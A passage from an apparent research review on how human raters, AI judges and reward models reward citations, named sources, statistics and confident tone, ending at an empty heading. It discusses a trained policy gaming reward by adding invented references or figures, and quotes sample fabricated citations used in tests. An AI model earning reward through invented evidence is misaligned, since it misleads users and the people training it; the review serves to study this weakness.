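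On SciArena, all four AI judges favoured diverse citations about three or four times as strongly as the researchers did. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also favoured longer answers on both datasets, while Skywork did not. A developer who labels preference data with Skywork would penalise a large number of citations much more heavily than one who uses Gemma.

The mismatch column is the most worrying for the reward argument because none of the four AI judges measurably penalised mismatches, even though they are visible in the text. If developers had used these judges instead of researchers to label the ResearchQA answers, the preference data would have lost most of the penalty for broken references.

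Hou and colleagues also took one answer from each ResearchQA pair and altered its reference list, leaving its text and citation numbers unchanged. They changed the publication years to future years or to wrong past years, shuffled the words of each title, or swapped the web addresses between references. The changes to years and titles made every judge less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the addresses reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

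So these judges do read reference lists, but they may not be checking whether the references are real. Every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a future year is obviously wrong and a wrong past year usually isn't. This may be because the past years made the sources look old, while the future years made them look recent. It is also unclear how many references had their years changed, because Hou and colleagues state elsewhere that ResearchQA's citations have no dates. Swapping the addresses had the least effect, though it came closest to a realistic fault, a real title whose link leads to the wrong page. Other tests of AI judges, covered later, vary citations in more ways.

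### Why the public and the researchers seem to disagree

Search Arena's users favoured more citations, while the researchers in SciArena and ResearchQA favoured fewer. The obvious explanation is expertise, since a specialist may already know the papers and may see a long string of references as padding. The researchers also had access to the sources, but the difference can't be attributed to checking them, because Search Arena's users could presumably follow links too and the studies don't report how often voters did so.

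The regressions also measured different things, because Hou and colleagues controlled for length, content and diversity, while Search Arena's main citation estimate apparently controlled only for the strengths of the chatbots. In Hou and colleagues' data, citing a new source increases both the number of citations and their diversity. Search Arena has no separate term for diversity, so any preference for varied sources raises its estimated effect of the number of citations. This difference alone could explain much of the apparent disagreement.

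Length may also have affected votes on SciArena in another way, because citations appear in the text there as names and years. Hou and colleagues measured length in characters, and they mention removing citations only for their comparison of content. If their character counts included citations, an answer with more citations had less other text than an answer of the same length with fewer. Voters who disliked such answers may have wanted the explanation that the citations displaced.

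In SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved documents, so an answer with more citations did not come from a wider search. In Search Arena, each chatbot ran its own search, so more citations could mean that it had found more. Voters might reasonably reward extra citations for that reason in Search Arena, but the reason does not apply in SciArena.

Neither study tests whether people prefer an answer with a citation to one without. Hou and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers cited something, and Search Arena compared chatbots that usually cited several sources. The first citation in an answer may impress people far more than the seventh. For a chatbot without web search, the effect of the first citation is the relevant one, because the alternatives are a plain answer and an answer with a reference written from memory.

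Both sets of votes are public, so someone could fit the same regression to each and see how much of the disagreement remained. Even if the result on numbers were completely reversed, the finding about irrelevant citations would be unaffected, because Hou and colleagues did not examine whether the sources supported the claims.

### Statistics, names and institutions

Neither of these studies measured whether people favour answers that contain statistics or name institutions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest. It reanalyses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first stated what mattered to them in an AI's answers, then rated up to four answers to each of their own questions from 1 to 100.

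Chen and colleagues counted the numbers and capitalised words per 100 words of each answer, leaving out capitals at the start of a sentence. They call this informational density. They found that an answer one standard deviation denser than another to the same question scored about half a point lower, after allowing for length and other features. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. On this evidence, people did not reward answers for containing more numbers and names.

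The measure is crude because it counts "Tuesday" the same as "Stanford", and the year of a battle the same as the success rate of a drug. The answers were also short (median 57 words), and Chen and colleagues did not count citations. Such a count could miss a preference for well-placed statistics.

The same study compares what people say they want with what they reward. On average, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100. Those who cared more about this than about other qualities did not give density noticeably more weight. Participants also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual, but not denser ones. If length makes an answer seem factual, a model can gain credit for facts by writing more, without adding any citation or statistic.

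The average may also hide differences between people. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on density has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across participants. If the weights follow a bell curve around −0.5, roughly four in ten people would favour denser answers. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, could not rule out that the weight is the same for everyone.

People seem to want sources for numbers. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 participants pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which of the two should have a citation. Participants chose sentences containing a number 61.9% of the time. They chose sentences with a person's name 51.7% of the time, close to chance, although Ando and Harada describe names as something people typically want cited. Participants chose medical sentences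 over those in each of the seven other categories between 57% and 76% of the time.

Wikipedia editors had flagged the sentences for faults such as vagueness or bias, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary prose. Only one participant judged each of the 2,596 pairs in the final dataset. The task also differed from choosing between two answers. A person who wants a source for a statistic may want to check it, and won't necessarily prefer an answer with more statistics.

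When choosing which sentences needed citations, all eleven language models that Ando and Harada tested picked sentences with numbers less often than people did, though GPT-5 came within half a percentage point. The researchers then trained five models on the participants' choices with direct preference optimisation. Agreement with people rose by roughly 9 to 12% relative to the starting level in three models and fell slightly in the other two. This is some evidence that preference training can affect which sentences a model selects for citation. Because the models only chose between sentences, the experiment did not test whether training would lead them to write more citations or more accurate ones.

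### When citations accompany better answers

Both Miroyan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues describe their results as correlations. A regression can allow for length because a program can count words, but nobody has a count of how well an answer was researched. Suppose voters ignore citations completely and pick the better-researched answer 75% of the time. Suppose also that the better-researched answer has more citations in 60% of pairs and fewer in the other 40%. The answer with more citations then wins

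0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%

of the votes. This corresponds to a weight of 0.2, about what Search Arena found, even though no voter in the example looked at a citation.

Omitting a control can make the estimated effect of citations too high, but adding controls can also introduce error. If a citation makes an answer seem more thorough, and thoroughness wins votes, then a regression that holds thoroughness fixed will exclude that part of the citation's effect, which can make the estimate too low.

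A reward model trained on the votes in this example could still learn to reward citations, since they help predict the winner. The policy could then earn the reward by adding citations without doing the research. Hou and colleagues also point out that AI judges can learn to rely on features that don't cause people's preferences.

Votes alone don't show whether citations sway voters or whether voters prefer well-researched answers that also contain citations. If citations sway voters, developers need voters who check them. If voters are already choosing well, the weakness is in the reward model, which needs some way to assess the research behind an answer. Telling these cases apart requires experiments with pairs of answers that differ only in their citations.

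## Experiments with human readers

An experimenter can isolate the effect of citations by showing the same answer with its links to some readers and without them to others, then comparing the ratings. Most such experiments measure how much readers trust a single answer, not which of two answers they prefer.

### The same search answers with and without links

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 American adults and showed each one nine questions on topics from gun control to vaccine schedules, with answers from Google's AI search summaries. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable reference links, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

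Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. The gain in trust was about 0.07 standard deviations, based on a standard deviation of roughly 1.25 calculated from the paper's regression results. This effect is small, and it is less certain than the main analysis implies, because that analysis treats one person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. When Li and Aral shuffled the group labels 500 times, chance alone produced an effect this large about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing.

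Li and Aral then tested whether a faulty link would undo the gain in trust. Each person in the group with links saw seven answers, three of which contained a faulty link, either broken or leading to an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was only 0.021 points lower, which could easily be chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but they changed only one link in each answer, so the experiment doesn't cover answers whose references are all invented. The result for irrelevant links is also imprecise because only two of the questions used them. The data are compatible with a loss of trust from irrelevant links as large as the whole gain from references.

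Google's own answer on government policy to fight inflation mistakenly recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Readers could have spotted the error from the article's title, but inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust.

On average, links added about six seconds and a third of a click per page, so few participants can have opened a source and read it closely. Participants took the most care over the first answer they saw, but a faulty link in that answer did not noticeably reduce their trust in it.

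### Links to random pages

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested both relevant and irrelevant citations. The 303 participants each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own through a special website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. Some groups received relevant links, which the website found by searching Google for the text of the finished answer. Others received irrelevant links, which the website had found for other people's questions.

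Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10 and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. This fits the suspicion that the first citation matters more than later ones, which could not be tested with the Search Arena votes.

In a regression that controlled for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, which puts them 0.13 points above no citations. This difference has a standard error of about 0.1, by a rough calculation from the group sizes, so it could be zero. Ding and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". They directly compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations readers had checked. Those answers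 averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly lower than the uncited ones.

The gap between relevant and random citations is puzzling because readers rarely checked where the citations led. Each citation was a number in square brackets, and its web address appeared only when the reader moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. If those answers alone produced the overall gap of 0.27 points, the ones with random citations would have had to score 2.7 points lower than the ones with relevant citations. They scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Ding and colleagues also tested whether readers' disappointment carried over to later answers and found no significant change.

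Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences between the people in the two groups, which had 110 and 87 members. Chance differences of that size could also account for part of the 0.39-point benefit from relevant citations. The regression overstates the certainty of both results because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

Ding and colleagues found that readers who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, because readers chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. Moving the mouse over a citation number also revealed only an address, so the experiment didn't measure what readers would have thought after opening the page.

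### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording can affect a reader who doesn't check facts in much the same way as evidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. The models were given hidden instructions to sound authoritative, to sound uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. Paid raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the answers. The three researchers annotated a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

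| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to researchers | Raters' figure as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. Complex language had no comparable effect on the number of errors raters marked.

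The last column is only a rough guide to how many errors raters caught, since they may also have marked true statements as false. It still gives some idea of how realistic the earlier example was, in which a model gained by inventing a reference if judges caught fewer than one in six. The figure is well below one in six for authoritative answers and slightly above it for answers with no special instruction, though these were factual errors of all kinds, not just false references.

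The sample has about 60 answers in each style, and fewer after Hosking and colleagues removed refusals, so their estimates of the error rates are imprecise. The models also wrote a new answer for each style, so the answers were not counterfactual pairs. Uncertain answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner experiment would keep the same false claim and change only the tone.

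A separate group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, which is closer to preference data than a trust rating is. Answers that sounded more assertive scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may come across as assertive because they are good. Their hidden instructions provide somewhat better evidence of a causal effect, as authoritative answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and uncertain answers scored lowest. However, the instruction to sound uncertain also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

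Li and Aral also tested the effect of showing uncertainty, using coloured highlights on otherwise identical text. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.157 points, which was more than links raised it, and answers with only orange highlights scored 0.338 points below answers with both colours. Readers had good reason to trust the orange claims less, but a model that flagged its weak claims would still be trusted less than one that made the same claims without a warning.

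### Speeches and articles that name their sources

Persuasion researchers had studied named sources for decades before chatbots existed. O'Keefe (1998), in *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect*, pooled experiments that compared messages giving the same information with and without naming its sources. The way these messages named sources is closer to "a University of Cambridge study found" than to a numbered link.

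In 13 comparisons with 2,106 participants, researchers varied only whether the message named its sources. Naming them made the message more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.073 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.128), or a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. In four comparisons with 553 participants, it also made the message or speaker seem more credible, with a correlation of 0.169, or about 0.34 standard deviations. The effect on persuasion is no larger than that of ordinary changes to a message, such as stating the speaker's overall conclusion, for which *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports a correlation of about 0.10 from 17 studies.

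Ten other comparisons named sources and also changed something else in the message. O'Keefe found no sign that such combinations worked better, though he notes that one might expect a message with both exact quantities and named sources to have a larger advantage over a plain one. The average correlation across the ten comparisons was 0.050, with an interval that included zero. This is weak and indirect evidence about statistics because the added features varied from study to study.

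Most of these experiments named sources that the audience probably respected, and some researchers tested this in advance. The few experiments that used poor sources had conflicting results. Naming poor sources seemed to make the message less persuasive than naming none in a 1978 experiment, but made it more persuasive in a 1972 one. An invented study at a famous university is more like the respected sources than the poor ones, because readers have no study to read and judge the name instead. If the older results carry over to chatbots, a policy would gain more by inventing a reference to Cambridge than by inventing one to an obscure blog.

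### Why people judge by cues

A common explanation in psychology is that people weigh an argument on its merits when they have the ability and motivation, and otherwise fall back on shortcuts such as believing whoever seems credible. O'Keefe reasoned that if this shortcut explains why named sources persuade, naming them should help a speaker with little credibility more than one who already has plenty. The studies he could find showed no clear difference, though they were few and nearly all had changed other features too. People may therefore use the shortcut even if it isn't the reason named sources persuade them.

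Other results fit the explanation better. Li and Aral found that links raised trust significantly more among people with less education and among those who did not work in technology. When people judge trivia quickly, even a picture that proves nothing can make a claim seem truer. In one example from *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, by Newman, Garry and colleagues, people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw the claim with a photograph of a bowl of macadamias.

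Readers also pay more attention to sources when a text surprises them. Bråten (2016) gave 71 Norwegian students a text that concluded either that mobile phones carry serious health risks or that they are perfectly safe. Students remembered more about the source when the conclusion contradicted what they already believed. If raters behave the same way, they will look harder at references for surprising claims and may overlook invented references for claims they find plausible.

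Paid raters often work in conditions where people would be expected to take shortcuts. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring the quality of a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on a quality judgement and less than three minutes on an error check. For the error check, raters had to look for seven types of error in two answers, and looking up even one doubtful reference could take most of that time.

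Instructing raters to check claims may not help if a citation removes the doubt that would have made them check. HelpSteer2-Preference required raters to search only when they were unsure, and a rater who reads "a 2019 University of Cambridge study" may not feel unsure. Raters could therefore be least likely to look up the false references that most need checking.

First impressions can also affect judgements of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes gave raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. Raters marked these answers as containing more factual errors, although they had been told to judge facts independently of the request. The researchers suspect that raters had decided the answer was bad and then expected it to contain mistakes. Similarly, a rater who liked an answer because of its citations might miss factual errors in it.

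If shortcuts are the cause, raters with more time, relevant knowledge or a stronger incentive to be accurate should rely on them less. Hosking and colleagues provide indirect support for this. They also collected quality scores from raters who had just checked for errors, and those scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error than the scores of raters who had only judged quality. Asking raters to look for false references before they choose might therefore lead them to penalize false references more. Varying how much time readers have would test the shortcut explanation more directly, but the experiments on AI answers described here did not do this.

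### From trust to votes

In a preference vote, readers pick the answer they think is better, and they may trust an answer without preferring it. Someone who wants help choosing study music may believe everything in a well-referenced answer and still prefer a shorter one that names a few albums.

The experiments above used different scales, but the same calculation can roughly translate their effects into votes. Suppose that ratings are normally distributed and that one random reader rates the version with a cue while another rates the version without it. If the cue raises ratings by d standard deviations, the version with the cue receives the higher rating with probability Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

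| Comparison | Outcome | d | Chance of the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links or none, Li and Aral | Trust | 0.07 | 52% |
| Relevant citations or none, Ding and colleagues | Trust | 0.17 | 55% |
| Named sources or none, O'Keefe | Persuasion | 0.15 | 54% |
| Named sources or none, O'Keefe | Credibility | 0.34 | 60% |

If these percentages held for votes, most would be close to the 55% in the earlier example of how training can amplify a mild preference. In the table, named sources affected credibility about twice as much as persuasion, which is a reason not to treat trust as a substitute for other outcomes. Only four comparisons measured credibility, though, so the true gap may be smaller.

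The effect on votes could be larger than the table implies. A rater in a preference project sees both answers, so differences between generous and harsh raters cancel out. If the same person's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.8, then with Li and Aral's effect the version with links would get the higher rating about 55% of the time instead of 52%. Seeing the answers together also makes it obvious that only one has links.

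Raters may also vote soon after reading, when a source's reputation has its strongest effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reviewed experiments in which people received a message and a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable source. People were less persuaded immediately afterwards than later. If the advantage of respected sources fades in a similar way, preference data would reflect it near its strongest.

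The effect could also be weaker on votes than on trust, because raters compare usefulness, clarity and tone as well. In Hosking and colleagues' data, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. If raters give little weight to whether an answer is true, a cue that makes it seem true may not change many votes. An experiment could measure the effect on votes directly by asking people to choose between versions of an answer with and without false references. The next section describes an experiment that gave AI judges this choice.

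### When relying on cues is reasonable

Relying on citations can be sensible even for someone who never opens them. Suppose that half of all answers are sound, and that 60% of sound answers include a citation but only 30% of unsound ones do. An answer with a citation is then sound 67% of the time, and an answer without one 36% of the time, so a reader with little time has good reason to prefer the answer with the citation.

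A checkable citation is also some evidence of honesty even before anyone checks it, because an author who invents a study risks being caught. This evidence is weaker when the writer is a language model, which has no career to lose and faces a penalty only if its training includes one.

Even a citation that supports the claim is limited evidence. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) cautions that a correctly cited passage can itself be wrong, or misleading out of context. Readers can allow for this by treating a citation as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but not as proof.

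Trusting an answer more because it has citations is reasonable only while sound answers are more likely than unsound ones to include them. Suppose that half of all answers are sound and that 60% of the sound ones include a citation. If training raises the share of unsound answers with a citation from 30% to 60%, the chance that an answer with a citation is sound falls from 67% to 50%. Readers who still rely on citations will trust such answers too much, and they may have no way to notice this unless they open some of the sources.

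## Experiments with AI judges and reward models

Experimenters can show an AI judge the same two answers twice, once as written and once with an invented reference added to one of them. Unlike a person, the judge doesn't remember the first comparison, so if its verdict changes, the cause is either the added reference or the randomness in how the judge writes its output.

The test is simpler with a reward model because it gives each answer a score. Suppose a reward model scores the plain answer about study music at 1.5. The experimenter adds "a 2019 University of Cambridge study found", changes nothing else, and the score rises to 1.7. The difference of 0.2 is the bonus b from the earlier calculations, measured on one answer. Averaging this difference over many answers gives an estimate of how much the cue raises the reward model's scores.

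It is hard to change only the cue in an answer. Experimenters usually have a language model make the edits, and it often changes other things too. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) told their editing model to change as little as possible, and that model and a second one both rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average. Yet one of their examples starts from a muddled answer to the question "Why can cattle fly?", which mentions that cattle have wings and then that they cannot fly. To make the answer more direct, the editing model opened it with "No—cattle cannot fly." The reward model's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Some of that rise may be a reward for directness, but the edit also made the answer clearly correct.

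Removing a cue causes a similar problem, because a model that removes the mention of a study may also remove its finding. He and colleagues mention a correction by Reber and others (2024) that rewrites answers a second time to account for imperfect edits. The experiments below use simpler safeguards, such as careful instructions, spot checks or a second model that discards bad edits.

### Invented books, quotations and links

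*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges for authority bias, the tendency to rate an answer higher because it appeals to an authority, whatever its content. It built on work by Chen and others (2024), who had found that fabricated citations could make AI judges less accurate.

Researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to make up a book, a quotation from a famous person or a web address for each of 150 pairs of answers from public preference datasets, then added it to an answer. In their example, an answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites page 143 of a book called *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics: The Art Of Decimal-Comparison*.

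The judges' settings allowed some randomness, so Ye and colleagues also measured how often each judge repeated its verdict when nothing had changed. The table compares the two rates, with the three kinds of reference averaged.

| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, invented reference added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
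| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

The last column is the most informative. GPT-4-Turbo changed its choice in about 15% of pairs after the edit, but it did so almost as often without one. The third column is based on only 150 pairs, so each percentage in it could be off by about six points, and the results for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are consistent with no effect. The comparison is also rougher because the second column comes from a larger set of 439 pairs.

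A bigger limitation is that the measure counts a change of verdict in either direction. A judge that switched away from an answer because it cited the invented book would count the same as one that switched to it. Ye and colleagues do report case studies in which a judge gave the citation as its reason for preferring an answer, so at least some of the changes favored the answer with the citation, as expected.

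Invented web addresses changed the judges' verdicts least often. Averaged over the six judges, verdicts stayed the same 82% of the time with an invented address, 78% with an invented book and 77% with an invented quotation. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because addresses are short and familiar to the models. An address also contains few details that could sway a judge working only from the text, whereas a book citation includes an author, a title and a page number.

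### References that lost votes

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, got the opposite result when they tried to use authority bias to cheat on Arena-Hard-Auto. This benchmark uses an AI judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, then calculates a score from the wins. If judges favor answers with references, adding many references to a model's answers should raise its score.

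They added references to the answers in two ways. In the first, they sorted the benchmark's questions into 11 broad subjects, collected real references for each subject, and appended them to the answers. These references suited the general topic but not always the answer. In the second, they collected five to seven references related to GPT-4's answer to each question and spread them through the text in the formal style of an academic essay.

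Both attempts roughly halved the score, by 49% and 48%. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often said it marked the answer down because the references were "unnecessary".

The size of the penalty is odd given how the same judge treated other faults. In a separate test on another model's answers, Feuer and colleagues made one important fact in each answer false, and the score fell by only 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. So the judge did not check facts carefully, and it probably penalized the references more for style than for any weakness in the evidence.

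The judging instructions may have contributed. In their main experiments, Feuer and colleagues had the judge rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness before giving an overall verdict. The instructions asked for a conversational and friendly tone unless the question called for something else. The judges' style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall verdicts. If the judge had the same instructions in the reference experiment, half a dozen formal citations would have broken the rule on tone, which mattered most to the verdict.

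In the first attempt, some of the references also had little to do with the answer. A judge can see without looking anything up that an answer about merging spreadsheets looks padded if it ends with a list of general programming manuals. The judge can't spot a single invented study this way if it appears to support the claim.

### Wrong answers that cite a Stanford study

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote the incorrect answers to include one or two fake citations and some scholarly jargon. The prompt gave it "According to a 2024 Stanford study published in Nature" as a pattern.

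One question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the incorrect answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that the phone dies.

The judge had to choose the factually correct answer without explaining its choice. Random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B 51.0%.

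Those figures do not show how much harm the citations did, for two reasons. Yin and colleagues do not report how often the judges were right about the original answers. They also made the correct answers worse. The main text describes these answers as left plain, but according to an appendix, the rewriting model made them sound casual. In one example, the correct answer on vaccines and autism begins "I believe" and ends "not totally sure though". A judge may have chosen the other answer because of this hesitation rather than the citations.

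That example is also flawed because the question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper confirmed, and the "incorrect" answer accurately describes what the paper claimed. The paper was real, though the journal later retracted it and Wakefield turned out to have committed fraud. A judge could pick this answer because it responds to the question, without deferring to the *Lancet*.

A second test in the same paper helps to separate the effect of citations from that of hesitation. Yin and colleagues again used questions from TruthfulQA, but made the incorrect answers sound completely certain, without citations, and the correct ones sound doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 92.4% and Gemma 92.8%. The judges' accuracy was between 20 and 42 percentage points lower when the incorrect answers cited research instead.

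This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the invented studies themselves swayed the judges. It isn't conclusive, because the two tests degraded the correct answers in different ways and may not have used the same questions. The rewriting prompt also allowed the incorrect answer two to four sentences, while the correct answers in the published examples are one sentence long, so some of the gap could come from a preference for longer answers.

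### The same test for judges and reward models

The last three studies tested only AI judges, but reward models affect training more directly. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI judges and 7 reward models on the same material.

One experiment started from pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, where human raters had already chosen the better answer. A Gemini model rewrote both answers in each pair, adding a feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For authority bias, the feature was a citation or an appeal to an authority. For "concreteness bias", it was specific detail, including numbers and technical terms, which makes this one of the few tests of statistics as an evidence cue. A stronger Gemini model then filtered out any pair in which it no longer rated the human-chosen answer as better. This left 380 of 500 pairs for authority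 and 362 of 500 for concreteness.

The measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. The table gives it for ten of the eighteen systems.

| System | Type | Authority | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose model | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | General-purpose model | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose model | 10.6% | 10.0% |
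| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General-purpose model | 28.2% | 45.5% |
| Auto-J 13B | Trained to judge | 42.4% | 75.1% |
| Prometheus 7B | Trained to judge | 62.5% | 68.6% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama 8B Instruct RM | Reward model | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama 8B Base RM | Reward model | 11.7% | 38.2% |
| GRM Llama 8B | Reward model | 12.4% | 26.8% |

Small language models trained specifically to judge did worst. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this training teaches them to rely on surface features. But these models are also small and fairly old, and they were poor judges to begin with. Prometheus agreed with people on only 62% of the original authority pairs. An unbiased judge that guessed at random on the rewritten pairs would lose half of its correct verdicts, so Auto-J's 42.4% for authority could be mostly noise, but its 75.1% for concreteness is too high to explain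 that way.

Citations had a modest effect on the reward models. In all seven, invented detail, greater length and attractive formatting each overturned more verdicts than invented authority did. If this holds more widely, a policy would gain more reward from adding numbers and jargon than from adding references. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because detail is often useful. Removing the specifics from a good answer can make it worse, so a reward model that then prefers the other answer may be right.

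The low rates for citations can hide a bonus large enough to matter in training. A cue changes a verdict only if it adds more to the score than the gap in quality between the two answers. Suppose that the gaps between better and worse answers are spread evenly from 0 to 5 points, and that a citation adds 0.2 points to the worse answer. The citation then overturns only the verdicts where the gap is below 0.2, or 4% of all verdicts, which is about the rate for the Skywork V2 model. Yet in the earlier example, a bonus of 0.2 raised the share of answers with a cue from 10% to 45% at a β of 0.1.

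During training, the policy's own answers to a question may be much closer in quality than the pairs in this test. If so, a small bonus will decide the winner more often, and average scores would therefore be more informative than changed verdicts. Zhou and colleagues report that the average gap between the better and the worse answer shrank in every reward model, but they give this result only for all the features combined.

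### Features nobody listed in advance

Zhou and colleagues chose their features beforehand, as most researchers do. RewardExplainer is meant to find the features a reward model favors without starting from a fixed list. For this, He and colleagues trained a language model to read two answers that a reward model had scored differently and propose features that might explain the gap. An editing model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes if adding it raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's.

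The two-way test is stricter than adding a cue alone, because some edits raise the score just by tidying the text. It is still fairly easy to pass, since a change of any size counts. If an arbitrary edit were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, about a quarter of meaningless proposals would pass both halves of the test. The trained explainers' proposals passed 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Proposals from an older method, which picks from a fixed list of qualities, passed 19% to 23% of the time, no better than the rough estimate for chance.

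In one published example, a user quotes a statement that FM systems are used for entertainment and asks what is used for entertainment. Adding "According to the statement", a very simple evidence cue, to a two-word answer raised its score by 1.2. Removing the phrase from a longer answer lowered its score by 1.4. At that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the version with the phrase would win about 80% of the time. The phrase adds no information, because the user has just supplied the statement. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration, but the removal was unusually clean.

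To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a feature only if it passed both edits and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human rater. After another language model had merged and filtered the results, six features remained. Three of them were padding, repeating the user's own details and adding loosely related topics. A fourth was more definite wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect". The other two resemble evidence cues:

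- *Polished prestige style* means formal or technical wording that makes ordinary content sound expert. The example turns "You can expect around 70% accuracy" into "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Despite the name, it has nothing to do with prestigious institutions.
- *Credibility through quantified uncertainty* means adding a precise range or confidence level. The example adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to the same sentence, although nothing in the question supports that figure.

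The second is more relevant because its invented statistic looks like caution. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave lower scores to answers that sounded unsure. A percentage may avoid that penalty by making doubt look like the result of a calculation. However, He and colleagues give no scores for these example sentences, so the reader cannot tell how large the bonus is.

The six features came from at most 50 pairs, all of them cases where the reward model and the rater disagreed, so they are leads to follow up and give little evidence of how common each bias is. The search was also less open than it sounds, because the prompt that generated the explainer's first training examples named "prestige language" and confidence, but not quantified uncertainty, among the shortcuts a reward model might reward. It is therefore not very surprising that the explainer later found prestige language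 and confidence.

Some of the training examples also came from Bharadwaj and colleagues' dataset of known biases, which could have steered the explainer further. In a related project, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have language models propose hypotheses about a reward model's biases and then test them.

In a broader analysis of 100 other pairs, RM-Mistral-7B appeared to favour explanations that used concrete examples, data or cited cases. He and colleagues don't count this as a bias, and often it wouldn't be one. But a reward model that can't check the data will presumably reward invented data too.

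Worked steps can have a similar effect. In one pair, the user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One answer gave v = 4 with "Confidence: 95%", and the reward model scored it 2.4. The other gave v = 24 after two numbered steps of incorrect algebra and scored 4.8. Both are wrong, but the difference in scores corresponds to the answer with worked steps winning about 92 of 100 comparisons.

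### Does a famous journal help?

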